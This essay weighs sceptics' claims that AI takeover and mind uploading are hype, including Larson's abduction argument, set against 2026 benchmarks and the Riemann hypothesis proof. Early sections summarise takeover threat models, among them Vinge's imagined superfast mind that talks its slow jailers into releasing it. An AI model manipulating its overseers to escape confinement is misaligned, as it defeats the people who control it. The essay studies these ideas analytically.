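# Are AI takeover and mind uploading hype? The sceptics' case and the replies

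## What is being claimed, and what would make it hype?

For more than seventy years, mathematicians, inventors and philosophers have predicted that machines will come to think better than people, and that human life will then change beyond recognition. Three predictions recur. The darkest is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's affairs against people's wishes. The second is that people will merge with machines through devices that connect the brain to computers. The third is mind uploading, which means moving or copying a person's mind to a computer. Sceptics, including the computer scientist Erik J. Larson, reply that such predictions rest on hype.

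Popular accounts tend to combine the predictions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, a 2005 article on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, told readers that people would merge with their machines by mid-century and then live extremely long lives, or perhaps abandon their bodies. Critics combine them too. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the security scholar Jon Lindsay (2025) mocks a prophecy in which believers upload their minds to a machine messiah while everybody else suffers the robot apocalypse. Combining the predictions may lead readers to dismiss takeover because they find uploading absurd, or to start believing in immortality because chatbots impress them.

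Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Definitions vary. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) requires common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains, while some of the definitions Lindsay lists cover only economically useful thinking. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

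As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can converse fluently on almost any subject and find new mathematical proofs. But they still fail at many paid jobs that a human professional would complete.

### Takeover, merging, uploading

Each prediction combines claims about what is possible, when it will happen, and what the consequences will be. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom much use for the others.

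In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) offered a thought experiment about whether people could contain a superhuman machine. He imagined a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with advice that sounded helpful and happened to let them out. This is a decent reason to doubt that people could confine a much faster mind, but it doesn't show that anyone will build one or that it would want to leave. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named human extinction as one possibility, but takeover need not mean extinction, and he also imagined a world that treats people roughly as people treat animals.

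Superintelligence also doesn't have to mean takeover. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to the cloud during the 2030s, which would make AI an extension of the person rather than a competitor. He forecasts that human minds will have grown many millions of times over by 2045. The connection would be made by a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it.

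Whether people can merge with machines depends on how much merging is meant. Vinge pointed out in 1993 that engineers could already join nerves to silicon for artificial limbs, and he thought that a link of even 100 bits a second would greatly help some stroke patients. Plugging into the optic nerve might yield a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely, and adding a channel of that size to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. Someone with a working implant can therefore truthfully say that people are joining themselves to machines, although nobody has demonstrated anything like Kurzweil's factor of millions.

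Uploading at least has a recipe. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, sets out the steps:

1. Scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it to microscopes.
2. Rebuild the network of neurons from the scan, and add computer models of how each type of neuron behaves.
3. Run the whole structure on a powerful computer.

The result is usually called whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Producing one would not settle whether the copy was conscious or whether the original person had survived, and Bostrom notes that even enthusiasts disagree about this. Dates are also looser here. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives "around 2045" for Kurzweil's merging, but only "one day" for the transfer of memories and personality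 to a digital medium. Success might not bring immortality, either. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a tape loop than a person, and that one which kept growing might feel little kinship with whoever it had once been.

### From Good to Bostrom

The fear of AI takeover is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them at some stage "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments about AI risk.

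I. J. Good, chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything again, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one by the end of the century.

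Vinge complained that Good had not followed this through, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, and saw four ways to it: computers that wake up, networks that wake up, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. AI and merging people with computers are therefore alternative routes. In the same paper, Vinge also raised the prospect of immortality and speculated about minds that can copy and merge pieces of themselves.

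In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recast the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology. Afterwards, he wrote, the distinction between human and machine would disappear and people could live as long as they wanted. He acknowledged that the Singularity would also amplify destructive inclinations. In the 2024 sequel, he keeps the date at 2045 and warns that people's survival is in question if they fail to meet the challenges on the way.

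By 2014 Bostrom had given up the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations". *Superintelligence* is about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The emphasis had clearly shifted, and one small sign is how writers quote Good's sentence about the last invention. In 2005 Kurzweil, and Bostrom in his history, both end the quotation before the condition about control, while in 2014 Bostrom includes it, though where a quotation stops is weak evidence on its own.

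Bostrom came to these fears from within transhumanism, the movement that had the hopes. Transhumanists think people can and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to give the movement an organisation and some academic respectability.

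The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed its position more sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at AI proposals from 1997 and realising what they would actually have done. MIRI now holds that human extinction is the default outcome of superintelligence, and wants AI development to stop until researchers know how to make such systems share human values.

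The hopes did not disappear, however. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024), Yudkowsky and a colleague, Nate Soares, would like people to enhance their own intelligence first, for instance by uploading, and leave the problem of safe AI to the smarter people who result. Much of the dispute has been among transhumanists. The AI developer Ben Goertzel (2015), for example, examined Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments at length in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

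Hopeful and frightened writers thus share the premise that people can build superintelligence and that most of what happens afterwards depends on it. They disagree about what it would do. A sceptic who refuted the premise would weaken both groups' arguments, but not the case for uploading itself, because none of Bostrom's steps requires a superintelligent machine.

### What makes a claim hype

Hype is stating a claim more strongly than its evidence allows, whether or not the speaker is sincere. The claim may overstate how likely something is, how soon it will happen or how wide its scope will be.

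Herbert Simon is a good example of sincere hype. Some years after the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, Simon, one of its leading figures, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" (quoted in *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book in The New Atlantis). He seems to have meant it. But success on small problems was very weak evidence for such a broad claim. The early programs proved theorems or solved puzzles in tiny, well-defined domains, and their methods often failed on larger problems. Bostrom gives the arithmetic for a program that finds proofs by trying every combination. With one rule and five axioms, finding a five-line proof means checking 5⁵, or 3,125, sequences, while a fifty-line proof means checking 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is out of reach for any supercomputer.

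Self-interest does not make a claim false. The AI company Google DeepMind stood to gain from the news that its software could work out the shapes into which proteins fold, but the news was true, and the company's founder, Demis Hassabis, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, as even Lindsay notes. Chemists can compare a predicted shape with one measured in the laboratory, so they can judge the claim without considering the company's motives. No one can yet check a forecast for 2045, so readers have more reason to ask who profits from it. Lindsay is therefore right to bring up the money, and one forecast he cites has investment in US data centres reaching $3 trillion by 2029. A profit motive is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it can't replace that examination.

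By this definition, a wild guess that comes true was still hype when somebody made it, and a writer can engage in hype in one passage but not in another. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge states flatly that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years. Later in the paper, he concedes that the Singularity might never come, because single neurons may compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case the computers of the day could fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. When Bostrom quoted the forecast in 2005, he used the abstract.

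### Four ways to be a sceptic

"It's hype" can stand for at least four different objections, and they need different evidence.

The strongest sceptical claim is that the predicted technology is impossible. Lindsay comes close to this, putting the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". Lindsay borrows the reason from the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that computers don't "give a damn", meaning that they cannot commit themselves to anything in a social world. Establishing the claim would take an argument that no machine could ever make such commitments, or that intelligence requires them, and Lindsay admits to having no room for one in a short piece. A probability that close to zero is itself a strong claim, and it can go beyond the evidence just as a confident prediction can. Lindsay also takes AGI to mean a single system that exceeds people in all areas,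 and an AI takeover might require much less than that.

Larson makes the more modest objection that there is no known path to human-level AI. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) leaves open whether machines will ever match human intelligence, which Larson calls a "scientific unknown", and denies only that researchers are already on the way there. Larson's reason is that nobody knows how to program the guesswork by which people explain surprising facts. It is hard to use this objection to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom remarks that a problem which looks hopelessly complicated sometimes has a simple solution, though the reverse is probably more common. The objection is less forceful against uploading, because the outline of a path exists, although the means to follow it do not.

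Other sceptics grant the possibility but say it is far off, and the record of past forecasts supports them. Forecasters in the 1940s often put human-level machines about twenty years away, and Bostrom observed in 2014 that the expected date had since receded by a year every year. Twenty years suits forecasters because it is close enough to attract attention, far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe, and perhaps about as long as the rest of their careers. This is a reason to distrust the forecasters, but, as Bostrom also says, it doesn't follow that the machines will never arrive. Each prediction also needs its own argument about timing. One reader who commented on Malo's post, for example, thought uploading was many decades away but extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away.

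The last objection would apply even if takeover were likely. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of hypothetical catastrophe draws concern and regulation away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. O'Sullivan cites the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which mentions labour and discrimination but places its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models. The order shows what officials prioritised, but it doesn't establish that such talk distracted them, because it doesn't show what they would have done for the warehouse workers if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

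## Does Larson show that AI is not on a path to human intelligence?

Larson's claim that nobody has found a path to human-level AI rests on a theory about how people reason. The theory comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference, or steps from what somebody knows or observes to a conclusion.

A wet street can illustrate all three. Deduction applies a general rule to a case. Rain makes streets wet and it is raining, so the street is wet. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Induction goes from cases to a rule. Someone who has seen a wet street on each of a hundred rainy days concludes that rain makes streets wet, though the street could be dry on the next rainy day. Abduction goes from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. The street is wet and rain would explain this, so perhaps it has rained.

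*LLMs for theory-building*, a post in the Squishy Computer newsletter, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction infers a result from a rule and a case, induction infers a rule from a case and a result, and abduction infers a case from a rule and a result.

Abduction would be a fallacy if treated as deduction, since many things besides rain can wet a street. Its conclusion is only a guess, which a good reasoner keeps checking. In TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, which draws on an interview with Larson, the person in the street notices that the sun is shining and the pavement is dry, gives up on rain, looks around and sees a tanker that washes roads. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) separates weak abduction, coming up with a plausible hypothesis, from strong abduction, comparing several and choosing the best, and the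 person in the street does both.

Some of Larson's examples are famous feats. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets when plenty of data still fitted the old system, and Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin works out that an orangutan committed a double murder. But Larson thinks people make the same kind of guess all day, for instance whenever they follow a conversation.

### The argument in four premises

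Larson's argument comes down to this:

1. Human-level intelligence needs abduction.
2. AI systems run on deduction, like the rule-based programs of the early decades, or on induction, like machine learning.
3. No combination of deduction and induction amounts to abduction.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.

Larson concludes that AI is not on a path to human-level intelligence, and that more data and faster computers will not change this.

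Larson disputes the belief that human-level AI is inevitable. In an interview, FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, he said that since nature had produced general intelligence, people should eventually be able to do so too. Readers often miss that he thinks it is possible, partly because he sometimes sounds more pessimistic. According to Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021), he told a conference that the quest for human-level AI was "doomed to failure" without a fundamental innovation, and the reporter turned this into a claim that computers will never achieve it. A reviewer for the Independent Institute suggested that the book's subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, should have said "don't" instead of "can't".

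Even if all four premises are true, they support less than Larson concludes. If nobody knows how to program abduction, nobody can justifiably call human-level AI inevitable, and Larson is right to call that belief a myth. But AI researchers could be on a path to human-level AI without knowing it. Whether they were on one in 2021 depended on what their methods would eventually produce, and neither Larson nor anyone else knew that.

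### How much of intelligence is abduction?

Most philosophers and cognitive scientists accept that people reason abductively, but they disagree about what abduction is. Larson uses the word very broadly. The New Atlantis reports that he places abduction "at the center of all intelligence" and follows Peirce in counting even ordinary sight, so that seeing an azalea as an azalea is a guess from raw sensation. This makes his first premise hard to deny, but it creates a problem for the second. Larson grants that machine learning is good at labelling images, and this weakens his argument however we explain it. Either the software that labels a photograph "azalea" is doing a little abduction, or a machine can do by induction what people do by abduction.

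Defining abduction more narrowly, as inventing an explanation that nobody has supplied, would avoid this. Abduction then looks more like one important ability among several, which is roughly how William Hasselberger, the philosopher who reviewed the book for The New Atlantis, sees it. He points out that abduction has a definite aim, unlike starting a friendship or having a long, wandering conversation, so one can at least imagine training an algorithm to do it. Hasselberger meant this as a reason to think that human intelligence is even further beyond machines than Larson supposes. But if he is right about abduction, Larson chose a part of human intelligence that machine learning had a fair chance of reaching.

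### Can induction produce a system that abduces?

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text. It receives a passage and predicts the next word or word fragment, and the training process then adjusts its internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text is clearly induction. Pietsch, a philosopher of science, has argued that neural networks, the kind of software behind these models, carry out a form of induction that dates back to the Middle Ages, in which one varies the circumstances of a phenomenon and watches what changes. Larson told TechTalks that such a system's inferences must therefore already "be in the data, so to speak", whereas people often draw conclusions that no past data contain.

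However, that describes how the system was made, and the finished system may work differently. Evolution works through blind variation and natural selection, without forming hypotheses, yet it produced people, who form them constantly. Training might likewise produce a system that proposes an explanation, tests it and drops it if it fails. To find out whether it has, we have to examine the system's behaviour or inner workings, because the label "inductive" describes only the training.

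Training has also changed since Larson wrote. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, calls the resulting models "large reasoning models". They write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a rewarded chain need not resemble anything a person has written.

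Larson defends the third premise on the grounds that the three kinds of inference are formally distinct, so two of them "can't be combined to get a third". But a digital computer's circuits work deductively, since each state follows strictly from the one before it and a fixed set of rules. Larson's reasoning would therefore imply that computers can't do induction, which is formally distinct from deduction, and every machine-learning program is a counterexample. A machine whose circuits do one kind of inference can run software that does another. Larson could answer that engineers know how to spell out induction step by step but have no idea how to do the same for abduction. That's a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the fourth premise.

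Larson has history on his side here. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers tried abductive logic programming, which he regards as deduction under another name. Later they tried Bayesian networks, which calculate how likely various causes are, and which he calls "abduction in name only". The formula behind them says that the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is proportional to two numbers multiplied together:

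P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The middle term is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and the last is how likely the hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of rain this morning was 30% and the chance of a road-washing tanker was 1%. The chance of then finding sunshine, a wet road and a dry pavement might be, say, one in a thousand after rain and 90% after a tanker. Multiplying the two terms gives 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 for rain and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the tanker, so the tanker is thirty times as likely. Some philosophers think choosing the best explanation involves nothing more than this. But the formula doesn't help anyone think of the tanker in the first place, so Larson's complaint is reasonable for weak abduction, the part that comes up with hypotheses.

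Machines may not need a theory of abduction to do it. Nobody knows how to write down rules for producing fluent English on any subject, either, and people who tried for decades got nowhere, but language models have learned to produce it. In 2021, "Nobody knows how to program it" was true of both abilities, in the sense that nobody could write the instructions by hand, but that didn't prevent machines from learning at least one of them.

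### Larson's language puzzles

Larson's field is natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, and he drew many of his hard cases from it. The Critic's *The limits of logic* mentions the sentence "the box is in the pen". A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are, which they can't learn from the grammar. Elsewhere in the book, according to the Independent Institute, Larson works through the deduction, induction and abduction a reader needs to follow a mundane story about a man buying groceries.

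The book also uses Winograd schemas. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, define one as a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two and contain an ambiguous reference that is resolved differently in each. Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021) gives the best-known example. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Levesque and his co-authors picked examples that are obvious to people and hard for a program to solve by a shortcut.

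The same article quotes a review of Larson's book by William Dembski, who wrote that machines still did no better than chance on these puzzles. His claim was already out of date, since several systems built on large language models had scored above 90% by 2019.

In *After AI*, a 2026 newsletter post, Larson admits that AI has answered his own puzzles too. He belongs to a class action against the AI company Anthropic. He says it "hoovered up" his book and then "impressively went about answering" the language questions he had presented there as notorious challenges for AI. He doesn't say which questions or how many.

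The admission is less damaging than it looks because, as Larson points out, the model may have trained on his book, which contains the puzzles and his discussion of them. The older puzzles have also been in circulation for decades. Everyday use is better evidence that models can work out what pronouns refer to. People type new and ambiguous sentences into chatbots all the time, and a program that only guessed at pronouns would fail to follow the conversation almost at once. Larson told FARSIGHT that a language model would not grasp the difference between a man riding a horse and a horse riding a man, but in 2026 he describes the models' answers as "impressively relevant and informative".

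His explanation of the change does more harm to his book's argument. Older language software read a sentence step by step and had trouble linking words that were far apart. A method called attention lets a model relate all the words to one another at once, and developers combined it with huge amounts of computing power and text. Larson calls this "a tweak", the removal of a constraint, and also a "quantum jump" in capability. But in 2021 he had told TechTalks that neither search nor learning would scale up to common sense without "a revolution in thinking about inference". He now says the jump came without one. Google's researchers published their paper on attention in 2017, four years before Larson denied in his book that anybody was on the right path. So on his own account, researchers were already on a path to solving his language puzzles, though it may not lead all the way to human-level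 intelligence.

### Do current models abduce?

Floridi and colleagues make the most careful case that chatbots don't actually reason their way to explanations. A chatbot asked why a car might fail to start on a cold morning may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil, then settle on the battery, much as a mechanic would. But they argue that the chatbot has only learned the pattern from many explanations written by people who had actually reasoned about cars. They expect the imitation to fail in unusual cases, such as a patient with an odd combination of symptoms. They also describe "over-abduction", in which the model offers an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information.

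This nearly reverses Larson's diagnosis. For Larson, the mystery is where hypotheses come from. Floridi and colleagues accept that language models easily produce plausible hypotheses, but say the models can't check them against the world unless engineers connect them to other systems. Many models now have such connections, and can search for documents, run programs and read the resulting error messages. Floridi and colleagues reply that needing these additions only proves their point about the model. They may be right, but Larson's question was about AI, and a system that combines a model with these additions could still be on a path to human intelligence.

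Several experiments in 2026 bear on this more directly. Arthur gave 120 people short puzzles, each with two observations and two possible explanations, and gave the same 160 puzzles to eight models. In one puzzle, Alec works at a renaissance fair and later has to make something look like part of the act. The possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance, which is the correct answer. People chose correctly 78.8% of the time. The seven reasoning models tended to produce longer chains of reasoning on the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations from about 0.23 to 0.55 after accounting for puzzle length, where 1 would be a perfect match.

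People and models also tended to fail on the same puzzles. People scored 82.5% on the puzzles that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur argues that a model which had memorised the answers would have got nearly all of them right, so the shared errors suggest reasoning. This is a decent argument against simple memorisation, but people did slightly worse than a coin toss on the puzzles R1 missed, so some of those puzzles may have a doubtful official answer. And a model without the special training in reasoning showed a correlation of 0.20 with people's results, which was not reliably lower than R1's.

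*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 collections of problems, separating tasks that require producing an explanation from those that require choosing one. On picking the better of two short explanations, the best score was 94%. On naming the diagnosis in a set of medical cases, the best score was 66% and the average was about 38%. The two tasks are only roughly comparable, because random guessing would score 50% on the first and almost nothing on the second.

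In their most interesting test for Larson's purposes, Salimi and colleagues gave the models 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a cyberattacker, a few at a time, and asked them to name a suspect after each batch. The models rarely changed their first answer. Larson considers this kind of correction part of abduction, as when the person in the wet street dropped the idea of rain on noticing the dry pavement. However, most of the models were small or fast, and for this test the researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to the minimum. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the strongest systems perform when they can reason at length.

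Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, did include leading models. They sometimes secretly altered the rules of a formal system, such as the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computation. The models had to work out from the system's behaviour whether anything had changed and, if so, what. They often noticed that something was wrong but struggled to identify the altered rule. When several alterations interacted, the models frequently found only some of them.

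So the models are still weak at abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey by Salimi and others, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage". But Larson's second and third premises imply that the models should have no way of doing abduction at all, so finding even one hidden rule out of three is more than we would expect if he were right.

### Unfamiliar games and the Riemann hypothesis

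Larson also said that induction cannot cope with novelty, because it relies on earlier observations. His interviewer at FARSIGHT gave the example of a chess master who takes up shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and adapts quickly, while a chess program would have to start from nothing. The ARC-AGI-3 test comes close to checking for this kind of adaptation. It puts a player into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, which involves a good deal of guessing at explanations and testing them.

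When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard conditions and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra's thirty-point gain shows how much depends on the software around a model. Developers also had eight months to practise on similar games, so the environments may have been less novel to the November models than to the March ones. Still, an approach that could not handle novelty should have stayed much closer to 1%.

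Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's user community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the approach, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

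Finding a proof, unlike checking one, takes more than deduction. Even for a fifty-line proof, there are too many combinations of steps to try them all, so anyone looking for a long proof must guess which intermediate results would be useful if true, and then check whether they are. This guessing is at least very similar to abduction. Claude also couldn't have copied the proof, because none existed yet. Floridi and colleagues suggest that when models beat people at reasoning tasks, the models may have been trained on many similar examples. That can explain the methods Claude used here, but it hardly explains how Claude and Alpöge combined them.

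Larson could reply with the argument he made about board games in 2021, that games are closed worlds with fixed rules and "Manhattan isn't Atari or Go". The same applies to mathematics, where a computer can immediately check whether a step is valid. No program can check a business plan or a difficult conversation that way. The proof is therefore strong evidence that these systems can do more than reproduce what was in their data, but much weaker evidence that they can handle everyday life.

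### Easy questions and paid work

Kelly and colleagues (2026), a group of Google researchers, collected 544 everyday questions that are easy for people in *Humanity's First Exam*. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when the models had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. Their exam probably makes failures look more common than they are in daily use, because they built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

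Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. If a lack of common sense were the main obstacle, we would expect more errors on questions about how people and things behave. Larson could point out that he counts perception as abduction, but he would then need to explain why the models do so much better at the abduction that language requires, which he presented as the harder problem.

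The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best system still falls short on more than half of the projects, so it is a long way from replacing a freelancer. But few people who thought that AI was not on a path to human intelligence would have expected it to improve so much in that time.

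Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against treating either the silly mistakes or the proof as the real evidence and dismissing the other. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments and no correct way to weigh them, so intelligence has no single scale on which to place a machine below or above people. AI is a "strange intelligence", with an unfamiliar mix of abilities and blind spots. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

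On this view, a highly intelligent model may still miscount the objects in a picture, and one that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis may be useless at running a shop. The argument could excuse any failure if used carelessly, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel limit it to single tasks or small groups of tasks, so failure across a wide range of goals would still count against a model. The Remote Labor Index is therefore better evidence for sceptics than any collection of funny mistakes. The argument also raises a doubt about Larson's question. "The path to human-level AI" suggests a single road with people at one point along it, but AI may do most of what people do without ever having a humanlike mixture of abilities.

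### Performance and understanding

Larson's best answer to all these results is that performing well isn't the same as understanding. He argues that the models produce the right words only because training captured patterns in what people wrote. He says that the text gets "appropriately regurgitated later", and that nobody has learned anything interesting about where human intelligence comes from.

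The distinction is real. A student can memorise last year's exam answers and understand nothing, and an examiner can find this out by changing the questions. Floridi and colleagues propose a similar test for machines, which is to give a puzzle an unfamiliar twist that a person will adapt to but a model may not. A system that understands should also change its mind when the evidence changes, and say so when it doesn't know. We can test for all of these. On close variants of easy questions, the best models were right most of the time, but less reliably than on a single try. They do well at unfamiliar games. In the one test of revising a hypothesis, weaker models did poorly. Together, these results look more like partial understanding, or at least partial success at what understanding is supposed to make possible, than like memorisation.

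One could insist that all of this is still imitation. Floridi and colleagues come close to this view when they say that newer models give better explanations because they capture the regularities of language more fully, which makes their imitation of human reasoning more convincing. But if every improvement counts as better imitation, no answer a model gives could count as evidence of understanding. The claim is then no longer a prediction about what machines will do, though it may still be true of what happens inside them. To test it, researchers would have to look inside a model, for instance to find out whether it keeps track of competing hypotheses and discards one when the evidence counts against it, or only produces sentences that read as if it did.

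Larson didn't take that position in 2022. He told FARSIGHT that Turing's test still held, and that "a legitimate test of language understanding" would convince him that a machine was intelligent. He also proposed testing whether robots and vehicles could find their way through unpredictable surroundings. These tests are fair because he stated in advance what would count as evidence of intelligence. By his own account in 2026, the models have at least answered the language questions he once thought hard, but he has not said that this convinces him.

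The distinction matters to someone who wants to know how people think, who may reasonably be disappointed by a machine that gets the same answers in another way. It also matters to someone who wants to know whether a machine has experiences, which is a separate question. But *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* argued that machines could not do certain things without abduction, such as follow an ordinary conversation. Once machines do these things, anyone who replies that they do them without understanding gives up the premise that abduction was necessary.

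### What Larson holds now

Larson remains a sceptic who thinks human and machine intelligence are very different. In *After AI*, he complains that the recipe for progress is now to secure a power grid, take everything people have written, and wait a few months. His newsletter's front page lists a 2025 post titled "There's No Escalator to AGI" and another that calls AI "still just automation".

Larson's next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with the investor Chee-We Ng, is due from MIT Press. He expects it in January, but the retailer Massive Bookshop lists it for 11 May 2027. According to the publisher's description on Penguin Random House's listing, most of the leading models still rely on statistical induction on a vast scale and have no grasp of meaning, consequence or purpose. On this account, intelligence comes from dealing with the world, guided by goals, feedback and a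 sense of what is relevant.

That is a more useful criterion than abduction because it is easier to see whether a system meets it, and AI developers are already working towards it. A model in an unfamiliar game has to act, observe what happens and work out what matters, and an agent on a freelance project has a goal, although a customer supplied it. If goals and feedback are what AI lacks, Larson has described something engineers can try to add, which he had not done for abduction.

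The new book's main recommendation doesn't depend on any of this. Larson and Ng want developers to stop trying to build autonomous, superintelligent agents and to make systems that support people's judgement instead. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years could agree with them, perhaps because of that expectation.

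## Could AI improve itself into superintelligence?

If AI reaches human level, it may not stay there for long. I. J. Good expected recursive self-improvement to take it far beyond people. Some writers use that term only for when people no longer take part in the research, but AI can start helping to build better AI while people still do much of the work.

Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better than them at designing machines. It doesn't follow that the machine could design one better than itself, and an intelligence explosion requires that to happen repeatedly.

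The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. His premises are:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to each premise, because a war or a decision to stop could interrupt the sequence. He thought AI would lead to AI+ because people would probably build AI by a method they could keep improving, such as a learning algorithm that engineers can adjust. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the process to get a superhuman child.

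To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. After 25 rounds, the newest machine is almost eleven times as capable as the original. But if the gain halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines would keep improving but never become more than about 21% more capable than the original, so self-improvement doesn't necessarily lead to superintelligence.

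### Can a designer build something smarter than itself?

Larson objects in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has seen a designer build something more intelligent than itself. People have human-level intelligence and don't know how to do it, so he sees no reason to think a human-level machine would know how.

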